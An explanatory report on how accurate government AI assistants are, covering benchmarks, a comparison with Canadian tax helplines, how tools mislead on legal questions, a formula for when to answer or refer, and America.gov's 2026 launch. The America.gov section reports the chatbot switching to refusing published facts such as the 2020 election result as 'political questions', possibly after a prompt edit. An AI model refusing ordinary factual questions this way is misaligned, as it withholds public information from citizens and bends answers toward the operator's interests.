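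The grading may also have been too lenient. On average, the models' replies contained between 5 and 17 more claims than the reference answers. Claims that the reference answer doesn't support should lower the score, yet these long replies scored surprisingly well. Either the replies repeated the same facts in different words or the grader accepted claims it should have rejected.

The models declined to answer only 0% to 1.4% of the time without sample answers, and at most 1.6% of the time when shown three. The software that detected refusals wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150, so several of the models may not have declined at all. The models plainly didn't know some of the answers, so they must have answered many questions they should have declined. GOV.UK Chat seems more cautious, since it declined 12% of the time.

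*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests models that can search the web on questions about federal, state or provincial, and local matters in the US, Canada and Australia. Three experts chose 576 official pages, and an LLM used them to write multiple-choice questions with eight options each, one or more of them correct. Two researchers checked every question and kept 4,097. A model scored a point only if it chose exactly the right set of options, which made lucky guesses rare.

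The best of the ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 78.3%, and the worst, Claude Haiku 4.5, got 45.5%. Five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions, compared with 77.3% for Gemini. The volunteers came from the researchers' circle and were probably more careful than most people looking up a rule. Companies have since released stronger models, so today's scores would probably be higher.

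Accuracy varied more by level of government than by country. Averaged over the ten models, it was 63.4% for the US, 62.0% for Australia and 59.1% for Canada, but 65.6% on federal questions, 62.6% on state and provincial ones and 56.7% on local ones. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because the models' training data contains fewer local pages. Local rules are also what landlords and people who run food vans or small shops most often need to know, and GOV.UK Chat doesn't cover council websites.

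The researchers then traced each wrong answer to a cause. On average, 34.5% came from models that didn't search, and 37.6% from models that searched but never found the right page. In roughly a quarter of cases, the model found the page and still got the question wrong, though it answered correctly when given only that page. Another 2.3% to 4.8% of each model's errors persisted even when it was given only the right page. In one of these, GPT-5.4 correctly reproduced an Australian rule on childcare for secondary school pupils, which covers children aged 13 or under and disabled children aged 14 to 18, but then ticked an option covering everyone from 13 to 18.

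A government assistant that always runs retrieval removes the first of these causes but not the others, and its accuracy still depends heavily on the quality of the search. Sending each question to a search engine once, word for word, and giving the models the top three results raised accuracy by less than one percentage point over answering from memory. Letting the models reword their searches and try again raised it by ten points. Frequent searching was not enough by itself, since Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on almost every question and still came last.

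### Other languages

There is very little evidence on whether people who ask in languages other than English get equally good answers. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* is entirely in English, although GOV.UK also publishes in Welsh. CIVI is also entirely in English, although Canada's federal government works in French as well. The Markup found errors in other languages when it tested New York's chatbot, but it didn't publish the totals needed to compare error rates.

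In the World Bank study, Jordan and colleagues found that AI tools describe public services better in countries whose main administrative language is well represented online. However, they asked all their questions in English and scored whether replies cited official sources, not whether they were correct. Their result suggests that a government working in a less common language will start at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show whether a Welsh speaker using GOV.UK Chat gets a worse answer than an English speaker. The Government Digital Service could find out by asking the same questions in both languages and marking the replies against the same reference answers.

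### Compared with a human helpline

Ian Murray, the minister who called GOV.UK Chat "much more accurate than the human context", also told The Times that it had been "tested to essentially destruction". In the quoted remarks, he gave no accuracy figure for British helplines. Canada has a figure for its tax authority because its auditors phoned the authority and checked what staff told them.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) reports on 167 test calls that auditors made between February and May 2025, asking general questions about tax and benefits. The auditors also listened to 153 recordings of real calls, 51 in each of three areas. The table shows how often staff answered accurately.

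| Area | Test calls: general questions | Real calls: general questions | Real calls: questions about the caller's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

The first column seems to support Murray. Since GOV.UK Chat's assessors also require complete answers, the fairest comparison may be with the share of test answers that were complete. That share was also 17% for individual taxes, but only 33% for benefits and 31% for business taxes.

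But accuracy depends heavily on the questions, as the second column shows. The same workforce got 17% on the auditors' individual tax questions and 50% on real callers' general ones. The auditors asked only about tax and benefit rules, while a real caller's general question might be a request for another office's phone number. The 50% is also rough, because only about a fifth of calls involve general questions, so the 51 recordings probably included about ten. GOV.UK Chat's 90% comes from a third set of questions, in another country and on every topic, and LITRG's test suggests that it would be lower on tax alone.

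Questions about the caller's own account, shown in the last column, are a bigger problem for the minister's claim. They make up about 80% of the calls that Canadian staff answer, and include the status of a benefit claim or an error message on logging in. Staff were right on at least 93% of the account questions about individual taxes and benefits. GOV.UK Chat can't answer such questions because it can't see anyone's records, and some people in the pilots said they wanted an adviser who could. DSIT's estimate that it could deal with up to half of calls may still be right for British call centres, but the Canadian figures suggest a smaller share for a tax helpline.

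The Canadian staff were also under pressure to be quick. Accuracy and completeness made up 9% of an agent's performance score, while call length and keeping to the schedule made up 45%. CIVI's volunteers, who had no time limit, scored 92.7%. On general questions, an assistant may well be more accurate than a hurried call handler but less accurate than a careful person with a search engine. Murray's claim is plausible when the comparison is with hurried call handlers, but no published British test supports it.

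In briefing notes for a parliamentary committee, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), the Canada Revenue Agency accepted the findings but called the 167 calls a small sample. It said its own reviewers had checked more than 130,000 calls and found them 94% accurate. The auditors had rechecked 51 of those reviews. On business taxes, the reviewers had rated every call accurate and complete, but the auditors found 90% accurate and only 50% complete. One reviewer marked a call as accurate after assessing a single answer, although the other answers were wrong. New York's technology office made a similar mistake when it graded its own chatbot. GOV.UK Chat's operator also produced the 90% figure itself, but it used a strict standard, which makes leniency less likely.

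The Canadian auditors also tested the agency's chatbot, Charlie. It got two of six tax questions right, while other public AI tools got five. Six questions are too few to establish an accuracy rate. Charlie was then a rule-based chatbot that could not write its own answers, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). The agency was already moving to a generative version, and in October 2025 it planned to expand that version's sources from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000. The agency reported about 90% accuracy in tests before release, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA’s $18 Million ‘Charlie’ Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*.

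The better argument for assistants is that people often can't reach a human. In the year to March 2025, the Canada Revenue Agency received more than 32 million calls, and just over 10 million of them reached an agent. Callers who got through waited 31 minutes on average. The phone system sent another 8.6 million to automated services without offering them an agent. An assistant that answers in 10.7 seconds and is right nine times out of ten is a large improvement on this, at least for general questions.

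Long queues and poor phone advice also make it less useful for an assistant to refer people to a helpline. The Government Digital Service eventually wants GOV.UK Chat to pass people to departmental staff when it can't help. In Canada in early 2025, someone referred to the helpline with a general question about their own taxes would have waited about half an hour and then, judging by the auditors' calls, probably got a wrong answer.

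## How should an assistant handle legal questions?

Many of the questions people ask a government assistant are legal, even if they don't sound like it. "Do I need a licence?" and "Do I have to pay this back?" are both about how a rule applies to one person. Official pages describe the rule in general terms, so an answer that accurately reflects them can still mislead the person who asked.

Exceptions and thresholds, such as the £100,000 income limit for childcare support, cause much of the trouble. The answer can also depend on the place and the date. In 2020 the IRS, the US tax agency, moved its deadline for filing and paying income tax from April to 15 July because of the pandemic, so a reply that relied on another year's guidance would have been wrong. People also rarely know which facts matter. The owner of a food van has no reason to mention that she trades until midnight unless she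 already knows that the rules change at 11pm.

### When a correct rule misleads

Suppose a permanent resident of the US wants to spend eight months abroad with a sick parent and hopes to apply for citizenship soon afterwards. She might ask Emma, the US immigration agency's virtual assistant, "Can permanent residents leave the United States for eight months?" Blank and Osofsky (2023) asked Emma this question in *Automated Agencies*, a study of how federal agencies use software to explain the law. Emma replied that permanent residents were free to travel and that trips of less than a year usually didn't affect their status.

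Emma had classified the question as one about permanent residence, and its answer on that topic was correct. But people who apply for citizenship must also show continuous residence, and under the agency's guidance an absence of between six months and a year may break it unless the applicant can prove otherwise. Emma did open a web page that contained this warning, but the warning was inside a tab labelled "What if my trip abroad will last longer than 1 year?", which someone planning to be away for eight months has no reason to open. Blank and Osofsky point out that a lawyer might have considered every immigration consequence of a long trip.

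Sometimes no official text settles the answer. During the pandemic, many permanent residents spent more than a year outside the US. Emma's reply implied that this put their status at risk, and the page it opened advised them to get a re-entry permit before leaving, which was too late for those already abroad. Yet a border official told NPR, the American public radio network, that officers were taking travel restrictions into account case by case. Blank and Osofsky worried that the reply would stop some people from trying to return, but accepted that an assistant that suggested officers might be lenient could lead people to take serious risks.

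### Simplexity

Blank and Osofsky call the underlying problem "simplexity", in which a government explains complex law in clear, simple terms without changing the law or pointing out its complexity. Simplifying the law itself would require reform, such as abolishing an exception. In an earlier article, Blank and Osofsky argued that simplexity is more powerful in an automated tool than in a printed leaflet because the tool's replies seem personal.

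Their main case study is the Interactive Tax Assistant, which the IRS put on its website in 2010. It grew out of software for the agency's own phone staff, who had been giving callers conflicting answers from printed guides. The IRS concluded that the software made its staff more accurate and consistent. In the public version, a user picks a topic (there were 55 in January 2021) and answers a series of fixed questions to reach a screen headed "Answers". The tool doesn't interpret free text. It typically received more than 2.5 million visits a year.

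Blank and Osofsky found that the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant often gave accurate answers on simple matters such as filing deadlines, but gave definite answers to harder questions where the law was uncertain. In one of their examples, a car salesman wants to deduct the cost of an MBA. The assistant asks whether he needs the degree to meet the minimum educational requirements of his trade. He answers no, and a few questions later it tells him that the cost is deductible. The IRS has often challenged such deductions in court, winning some cases and losing others.

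In another example, parents want to know whether their daughter's swimming scholarship is taxable. The assistant asks how much of it is payment for services she must perform. The university expects her to compete and may ask her to help with fundraising, so they choose "All", and the assistant replies that the scholarship is taxable. But under a 1977 IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship isn't taxable if the university would keep paying it when the student could not take part, for example because of an injury. The assistant never asked whether the university would do so. The offer letter made the money depend on her fitness, so the right answer is unclear, which is a reason for a more cautious reply.

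An audit might reveal the salesman's mistake. But the parents would pay tax they might not owe, and nobody would have much reason to tell them. Errors of this second kind are probably underreported everywhere, because the people they harm don't find out.

Blank and Osofsky offer these cases as examples and don't estimate how often the tool misleads people. They also didn't interview users, so they can't show how many acted on its answers. In their ten interviews with officials in autumn 2021, one official said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because the agency never published a reply it hadn't approved. Emma's reply about travel had also been approved, but as the answer to a different question. Some officials thought that people didn't really rely on these tools, since anyone taking a legal step would still have to fill in a form. Agencies also counted it as a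 success when a tool answered "I don't know" less often, but a tool can improve on that measure by answering more questions, even if the answers are wrong.

Their later book, *Automated Agencies* (2025), draws on research that ran until 2023. It accepts that automated tools are efficient and easy to use, but argues that they may mislead people and that agencies often make the problem worse. In *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect*, a response to the book, law professor Lawsky points out that the government tools the book covers only selected from prewritten text. She compares them to official guidance cut into smaller pieces.

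An LLM can combine the travel rule and the citizenship rule in one reply if retrieval finds both. But no official has approved the sentences it writes, so an agency can no longer defend its answers by saying it vetted them carefully.

Lawsky also suspects that people are happiest with simple, colloquial replies, and that an accurate account of complex law is unlikely to please non-lawyers. If she is right, an agency that judges its assistant by user satisfaction will tend to reward simplexity.

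### The 2022 recommendations

Blank and Osofsky did their study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure. ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) contains 20 recommendations, which other agencies are free to ignore. The ones that matter most for legal questions are:

- Where the law is unsettled, or its application depends heavily on the facts, agencies should be open about the limits of the advice. Where practicable, they should also give access to the statutes, rules and decisions behind it.
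- A tool should put people in contact with a human when it can't answer their question or they are having difficulty using it.
- Agencies should correct and update a tool promptly, show the date of the last update, and keep a searchable public archive that explains the changes.
- Users should be able to get a written record of the conversation with the date and time on it.
- If an agency believes it can depart from what its tool has told someone, including when it imposes penalties, it should announce this prominently, both to users in general and in the written record.

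Blank and Osofsky went further and proposed that when a tool gives everyone the same statement, people should be able to hold the agency to it. They didn't extend this to answers that depend on what the user enters, partly because someone could enter false facts to get a convenient answer. But they thought people who reasonably relied on either kind of answer should have a defence against penalties. ACUS only asked agencies to consider such a defence.

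ACUS adopted its recommendations a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and some don't fit an LLM well. For example, it asked agencies to publish all of a tool's programmed questions and responses, which is impossible when the model writes a new reply each time. The recommendation on human contact has a different weakness. It applies when a tool fails to answer or the user is struggling, but the permanent resident got a clear answer and had no difficulty. Emma would have had to offer the contact alongside the answer to help her.

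The written record is still useful, perhaps more so now that two people can get different replies to the same question. LITRG advises people who ask GOV.UK Chat about tax to take screenshots.

### Four ways to respond

An assistant that has found a relevant rule can quote it and link to the page, ask the user a question, give the rule with its exceptions, or refer the user to a person.

A quotation with a link removes the risk that the model will turn "may" into "must", but the user still has to read official prose and decide whether it applies, and many people won't. One official told Blank and Osofsky that testing had shown that "people don't read and they don't want a lot of content". The quotation must also come from the right passage. If Emma had quoted the travel rule word for word, it would have misled the permanent resident just as badly.

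When an assistant asks a question first, the user spends a few seconds answering and gives up a little privacy. For the permanent resident, "Are you planning to apply for citizenship?" would have been enough. But the question has to be about something the user knows or can find out. When the Interactive Tax Assistant asked the swimmer's parents whether the scholarship was payment for services, it was asking them the legal question they needed help with. They could have answered "Would the university stop the scholarship if she were injured?" by reading the offer letter or phoning the university.

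Even a knowledgeable model can do badly in conversation. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people use AI advice. In one, by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. Those using an LLM identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, although the same models identified one in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. The models are old, but better ones would still depend on people to describe their situation and understand the reply.

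If an answer includes the exceptions, the assistant doesn't need to ask the user for more information. The reply to the permanent resident could begin, "Usually yes, but if you plan to apply for citizenship, a trip of more than six months may count against you." Such answers are longer, and most readers will have to read past exceptions that don't apply to them. Agencies had shortened their replies after users complained about too much content. The order of the sentences also matters, as LITRG found with the winter fuel reply. Blank and Osofsky think a brief warning with a link would usually be enough, and note that one IRS guide flagged unsettled law with an exclamation mark inside a triangle.

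Referral to a person is the best choice when the answer depends on judgment, or on facts that users would not think to mention. It can also take the most time. In 2021 IRS staff answered only 11% of the calls they received. When Blank and Osofsky did their study, neither Emma nor the Interactive Tax Assistant automatically offered users a way to reach a person. Emma's users had to leave the chat and search the agency's website to find one. The Government Digital Service found in its first pilot that it needed other ways to redirect people when GOV.UK had no answer. An assistant can also refer people to help outside government. For complex tax questions, LITRG suggests a professional adviser, or the charity TaxAid for people on low incomes who qualify.

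### When to answer and when to refer

The choice between answering and referring depends on how likely the answer is to be right and on what each outcome is worth to the user. Let *b* be the benefit of a right answer, *c* the cost of a wrong one and *r* the value of a referral, all compared with getting no help. If the chance that the answer is right is *p*, then answering is worth, on average,

$$pb-(1-p)c$$

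The assistant should answer only if this is greater than *r*. Rearranging gives

$$p>\frac{c+r}{b+c}$$

Suppose a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, so *c* = 9*b*. If a referral is worthless (*r* = 0), the assistant should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.90. If a referral is worth 30% as much as a right answer (*r* = 0.3*b*), the threshold rises to 0.93, because a better alternative makes it less worthwhile to risk an error.

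The table applies the rule to three questions. The costs are only illustrations.

| Question | Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold if *r* = 0 | Threshold if *r* = 0.3*b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the council office open? | *b* | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Do I need a licence for my van? | 9*b* | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Do I have to leave my home by Friday? | 99*b* | 0.99 | 0.993 |

Someone who gets the wrong opening hours wastes a trip and discovers the mistake on arrival. A tenant who wrongly believes she must be out by Friday could give up a home she had a right to stay in and never learn that she had a choice. A right answer is also worth much more to her than opening hours are to anyone, but what matters is the ratio of the harm from a wrong answer (*c*) to the benefit of a right one (*b*), and losing a home is very hard to undo.

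The threshold can also differ between two answers to the same question. If the assistant wrongly suggests that the tenant may have a defence and should get advice today, she loses an afternoon, but if it wrongly tells her that she has no defence, she may lose her home. So an assistant could reasonably give the first answer on much weaker evidence than the second.

The value of a referral depends on how quickly and reliably the tenant gets help. If she can speak to a housing adviser within the hour, *r* may be close to *b* and the threshold close to 1, so the assistant should nearly always refer her. If the helpline is as slow and unreliable as Canada's was on general questions about individual taxes, *r* could even be negative. With *c* = 9*b* and *r* = −0.5*b*, the threshold falls to 0.85. A government that cuts its phone staff therefore strengthens the case for letting its assistant answer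 doubtful questions, which is an uncomfortable result.

A clarifying question can change the decision by raising *p*, the chance that the answer is right. If Emma's travel answer had an 80% chance of being right for whoever asked, it would fall short of a 93% threshold. If asking about citizenship raised that chance to 97%, Emma could answer. It makes sense to ask such a question before referring someone to a queue.

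The formula also shows that an average accuracy figure is not enough to judge whether an assistant's answers do more good than harm. If GOV.UK Chat had exactly a 90% chance of being right on every question, and every error did nine times as much harm as a right answer did good, its answers would do as much harm as good overall. The real balance is probably better, because many of the answers that failed its strict test were only incomplete, and it is surely more reliable on some questions than on others. The formula treats every answer as either right or wrong, so an operator would have to decide how to count partial answers.

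Estimating *p* is harder. One approach is to tell the model the threshold and let it judge its own confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating such a threshold in the instructions for standard LLM tests. At a 90% threshold, a wrong answer loses nine points, a right one gains one, and "I don't know" scores zero, which is the same as *c* = 9*b* and *r* = 0. The paper calls it impractical to base the penalty on real harm, because the harm depends on the question, the use and the user. But a public body is better placed to do this than the designers of a general test, since it knows the fines and deadlines attached to its own rules.

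Models don't reliably follow instructions to answer only when their confidence is above a set percentage. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested such instructions on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The wording used with GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and only 34.4% above that. An agency that wrote its threshold into the system prompt would therefore have to retest the wording whenever it changed models.

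A model can decline some questions without declining the right ones, which is the distinction behind the title of *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a similar scoring rule to train models, but cautions that the rule gives a model an incentive without ensuring that it knows its real chance of being right.

Operators can judge a model's accuracy more dependably by having experts mark its answers on each topic than by relying on the model's own estimate. If it were right on 97% of questions about driving licences and 75% of questions about capital gains tax, the operator could let it answer the licence questions and refer the tax questions elsewhere until it improved. This would still miss the occasional hard question within an easy topic, but the public could see the thresholds and object to them.

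### Do warnings change what people do?

Agencies often rely on disclaimers to deal with remaining errors. The Government Digital Service counts GOV.UK Chat's policy of not giving advice as a safeguard, along with its reminders to check the original guidance.

This may be a fair description of the design, but the replies don't always match it. In the winter fuel reply, the assistant told the user that "you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment", which is advice and not just information. Whatever its legal effect for the agency, a disclaimer protects users only if the assistant actually declines to advise or if users treat its replies with more care.

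The 2024 pilot gave reasons to doubt that users would check answers. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes a trial with 1,000 invited users and reports that some people underestimated or dismissed the risk of error because they associated GOV.UK with credibility and a duty of care. The service didn't say how many. One reader commented that this was a reason not to use chatbots on GOV.UK at all. The designers later added step-by-step warnings that made most research participants aware that answers could be wrong, but people who know this may still not check a particular answer.

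Experiments suggest that general warnings do little to close that gap. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) ran a randomised trial with medical students who used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and showed the standard warning to only some of them. Blanchard and colleagues report that the warning made no significant difference to how far the students followed ChatGPT's advice. They also review a study in which Spearing and colleagues made people more sceptical of AI in general without significantly reducing the influence of specific false claims that an AI had written.

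Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a slightly better result. They tested 400 people on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and on estimating the number of beans in a jar from photographs. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. They could earn a bonus of up to 20% of their pay for correct answers. Different groups saw the advice unchanged, with a disclaimer, with the model's uncertain words highlighted, or with the answer only implied.

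All three changes tended to make people rely on the advice less, including when it was right. Only the disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad, and only on the reasoning questions. Participants often became more confident after wrongly trusting or rejecting the advice.

Even that modest benefit may not carry over to a government assistant. Bo and colleagues deliberately left out factual questions that people either know or don't, and all participants had their own answer before seeing the advice. Someone who asks whether a scholarship is taxable usually has no answer to compare with the reply and can't work one out by thinking harder.

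Lawsky also suggests that people may mistake general guidance for personal advice when it comes in a friendly, conversational reply, even with plenty of disclosures. Something similar happened with ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s that imitated a therapist by turning people's remarks back on them. Some users who knew it was a machine soon forgot, and insisted that it understood them. People who can't afford a lawyer would be worst off, because they would have no individual advice and wouldn't know that they lacked it.

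Blanchard and colleagues found that measures that make a particular answer easier to check worked better. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources, but explanations without sources made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Cabrera and colleagues found that telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them spot its errors in three kinds of task. So GOV.UK Chat's links to its sources are probably a better safeguard than its statement that it doesn't give advice.

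For a legal question, the most useful warning is probably one that states the assumption behind the answer. "This is only true if your pension is your only income" takes seconds to read, as does "AI can make mistakes", but it also helps a pensioner with a part-time job see what to check. This is an informed guess, because Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of real services like GOV.UK Chat. The Government Digital Service could test it by showing half its users the general reminder and the other half the specific assumption, then comparing how many in each group open the source or ask a follow-up question.

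## What should an assistant say about politically contested matters?

Official sources settle some political questions as firmly as they settle filing deadlines. The US National Archives publishes the electoral votes for every presidential election, so an assistant that reads federal pages can find out who won in 2020. But the government that runs the assistant may not want it to answer. On 29 September 2026, the day America.gov launched, the site told people in the morning that Joe Biden had won, but by about noon it was refusing to answer.

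### America.gov's first two days

President Donald Trump unveiled the site in Washington that Tuesday morning. According to Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, the White House's National Design Studio built it on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, and it is run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's property and purchasing. People can use it without an account, type or speak their questions, and upload a letter from an agency to ask about it. Oberoi reported that its operators present it as politically neutral and say it gives no campaign or party information.

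At the launch, Trump signed an executive order that gives the White House budget office 90 days, until 28 December, to tell agencies how to connect their services to the site. The order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year, but excludes tax filing, the military and the intelligence agencies. The site's next version, due in early 2027, is meant to let people enrol in Medicare or apply for a passport.

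Associated Press reporters tried the site during the event. Their story, published by ABC News as *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), reports that the site's first replies contradicted Trump on several subjects. According to the replies, official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the 2020 result. The Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and Trump had already been elected twice. Federal science pages attributed recent warming largely to human greenhouse gas emissions, though Trump has called climate change a hoax. Trump also told the audience that he was the first president to forgo his salary, but the site listed Washington, Hoover and Kennedy as having refused theirs.

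The replies began to change while Trump was still speaking. Asked again about the 2020 election, the site answered that it couldn't deal with "political questions". It gave the same response when the reporters asked whether Trump had been impeached and whether a jury had convicted him of felonies, both matters of public record. ABC News last updated the story at noon, so the refusals had apparently started by then.

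The refusals soon spread beyond elections. In the morning, the site cited official price data showing that groceries had not "fallen sharply" since January 2025, contrary to Trump's claim that prices had come way down. By the afternoon it refused the same question, and by the evening it was answering such questions again, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the administration. At 3:22pm, *Trump's New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* (Katz, 2026) reported that the site had named Biden the winner and then stopped answering.

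In *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, Lotz (2026) found that the bot's answers on Wednesday depended on who asked and when. At about 9:15am, Lotz asked who had won the 2020 election, and the bot replied, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." It gave similar refusals to questions about Barack Obama's birthplace and the mob attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. It also refused to answer an editor in New Jersey, but a colleague in Arkansas was told that Biden had won by 306 electoral votes to 232. In Florida, rewording the question changed the response. By about 4:45pm, when the article came out, Lotz was again getting the answers the bot had given on Tuesday morning.

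Other reporters' accounts of that day conflict. According to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026), CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale wrote that the site would no longer answer a question about whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history. But The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, quotes the site clearly answering that same day that official data didn't support "worst inflation ever". The site refused to answer AFP's question about fraud in 2020. Dale and AFP may have asked at different times or used different words.

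### Why did the answers change?

Someone may have edited the system prompt or tightened a guardrail during the launch. That would explain why refusals on the election, the impeachments and the convictions appeared together, with the same stock phrase. It would explain why answers returned on Tuesday evening, disappeared for some users by Wednesday morning and came back that afternoon only if someone changed the settings several times.

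David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal government's personnel agency, gave Lotz some harmless explanations. A question about 2020 may fall at the edge of what the model treats as too political, so the model could answer it one minute and refuse the next. If every such question had an even chance of refusal, the Associated Press's three refusals in a row would happen one time in eight, which is not rare. Chance is a poorer explanation for several newsrooms getting answers in the morning and refusals a few hours later. But some early refusals may have gone unreported, because a reporter who was refused at 10am had no story to write.

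Nesting also pointed out that Gemini and Grok may treat such questions differently. If the site sends some questions to one model and some to the other, colleagues asking at the same moment could get different replies. This can't explain a shift during the day unless the share of questions going to each model also shifted.

His last suggestion was caching, or storing a reply and reusing it for later users. America.gov warns that some answers may be up to two hours old. Caching can't originate a refusal, but it can make it harder to tell whether one came from policy or chance. If the cache stored a single chance refusal, everybody who asked the same question over the next two hours would get it, and it would look like a policy. If the policy did change, some users would still get old answers for a while, so the difference between old and new replies would look random.

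An edit on Tuesday, partly obscured by one or more of these other effects, is probably the best explanation, but that is an inference. Fortune ran the Associated Press story under a headline that blamed the White House, but the story's text, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026), describes only the change in the answers. Even a deliberate edit could have had a respectable motive, such as enforcing a neutrality rule that the operators had meant to apply from the start. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that probability might explain the changes, but that the guardrails could also be bringing the answers into line with what the president or his party wants.

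The government has done little to narrow this down. On Tuesday afternoon, an unnamed White House official told Dale that America.gov would "continue to be updated" with more features and "the most accurate information from the federal government". The official added that "the President and Administration have been clear about issues surrounding the 2020 election", according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). Neither remark confirms or denies that anyone changed the settings. The GSA did not immediately respond when Lotz asked about the site's guardrails, and the chatbot would not share its instructions.

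Neither body appears to have since explained the refusals. Later discussion turned to services, and at the end of October former government technology leaders proposed changes to the systems that decide who is eligible for benefits and enrol them (Robles, 2026, *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov*).

Outsiders could have learned more by sending the same ten questions every ten minutes from three or four places. Refusals that began on all ten questions at once would suggest an edit, while refusals that came and went separately on each question would suggest chance. A dated history of the system prompt would settle the question faster.

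### Four kinds of contested question

In refusing Lotz's question, the assistant treated election results, which are published counts, as political commentary. Questions about voting can be of four quite different kinds.

"Who won the 2020 presidential election?" asks for a **settled fact that politicians dispute**. The states certified their results, Congress counted the electoral votes, and repeated audits and recounts found no significant fraud. The assistant should briefly answer that Joe Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232, and link to the official count. If the user asks about fraud, the answer should mention that people looked for it. America.gov's wording, "Official sources do not show" fraud, could mean either that investigators searched and found little or that the software found no relevant page. New York's "no regulations" answer on cash may have been wrong because the software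 found no relevant page.

"Do voter ID laws reduce turnout?" is an **open empirical question**, meaning it has a true answer but researchers disagree about what it is. Some studies of state laws find a small fall in turnout and others find no measurable effect. The assistant should report this range, briefly explain why the studies differ, and avoid a confident yes or no. Restricting it to official sources can make this harder. Congress's auditors estimated in 2014 that new ID rules had lowered turnout in Kansas and Tennessee. An assistant that reads only federal pages could present that estimate as all the evidence and leave out later academic work that found almost no effect.

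"Should voters have to show ID?" is a **value question**. Evidence can change someone's answer, such as how rare impersonation at polling stations is or how many people lack ID. But people who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about how to weigh a small risk of fraud against a small burden on voters. The assistant can explain what the law now requires in the user's state and what each side argues. It should not recommend an answer, because the government would then be telling voters what to think about election rules in which it has a direct interest.

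A citizen who asks "What is the administration's position on voter ID?" is asking a factual question about what officials have announced, and is entitled to a plain answer. The assistant should attribute the position and date it, for example by explaining that Trump signed an order in March 2025 seeking documentary proof of citizenship for the federal voter registration form, and that opponents challenged it in court. Attribution lets the assistant accurately report that the president says the 2020 election was stolen without making the false claim that it was.

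Many questions mix these kinds. For "Can Trump run again in 2028?", the settled part is that the 22nd Amendment bars him from being elected a third time. No court has decided the legal argument over whether a former president could return to office another way, such as by succeeding from the vice-presidency. America.gov's reply on Tuesday kept to the settled part and added that it was not giving legal advice.

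The name of the department at the Pentagon is also a mixed case. America.gov called it the Department of Defense, and the reporters listed this among the replies Trump wouldn't like, because he signed an order in 2025 aimed at rebranding it as the Department of War. Both names have an official source, so a fuller reply would have given the name Congress wrote into law and then the one the president prefers.

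### Comparing the policies

An operator could tell its assistant to refuse political questions, report the official record with sources, set out the main views, or state the government's position. The table shows how each policy would handle the four questions about voting.

| Policy | Who won in 2020? | Do ID laws reduce turnout? | Should voters show ID? | What is the administration's position on ID? |
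|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse anything political | Withholds a published result | Withholds evidence | Avoids taking sides | Withholds a public position |
| Report the official record with sources | Good answer | Only what agencies have published | Current law only | Good answer, if attributed |
| Set out the main views | Suggests doubt where there is none | Good answer | Good answer | Misses the point |
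| State the government's line | False, under this president | One-sided | Partisan | Good answer |

America.gov switched between the first two policies within a few hours, which gives some real answers to judge them by.

Reporting the record worked well on Tuesday morning. According to the AFP story, the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that government records generally supported the answers, even when those records contradicted the administration. The site also replied that South Korea had not stopped paying its share of the cost of US troops under Biden, and that official data did not support Trump's claim of $21 trillion in investment. The assistant could give these answers by comparing a specific claim with a specific record, without having a view on Trump.

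The weaknesses of this policy are less obvious. The record may be out of date. Raw Story's *Trump's ‘woke’ government chatbot sparks mockery hours after launch for 'betraying' him* (2026) reported that on launch day the site called the sitting president "former President Donald J. Trump", perhaps because it had found a page from Biden's term. The record may also cover less than the claim in dispute. Trump had claimed that tens of thousands of farms went bankrupt under Biden, and the site cited 139 bankruptcies in 2023 under Chapter 12, which is for family farmers. That figure covers only one year and one type of bankruptcy, though adding the others would not plausibly bring the total near tens of thousands.

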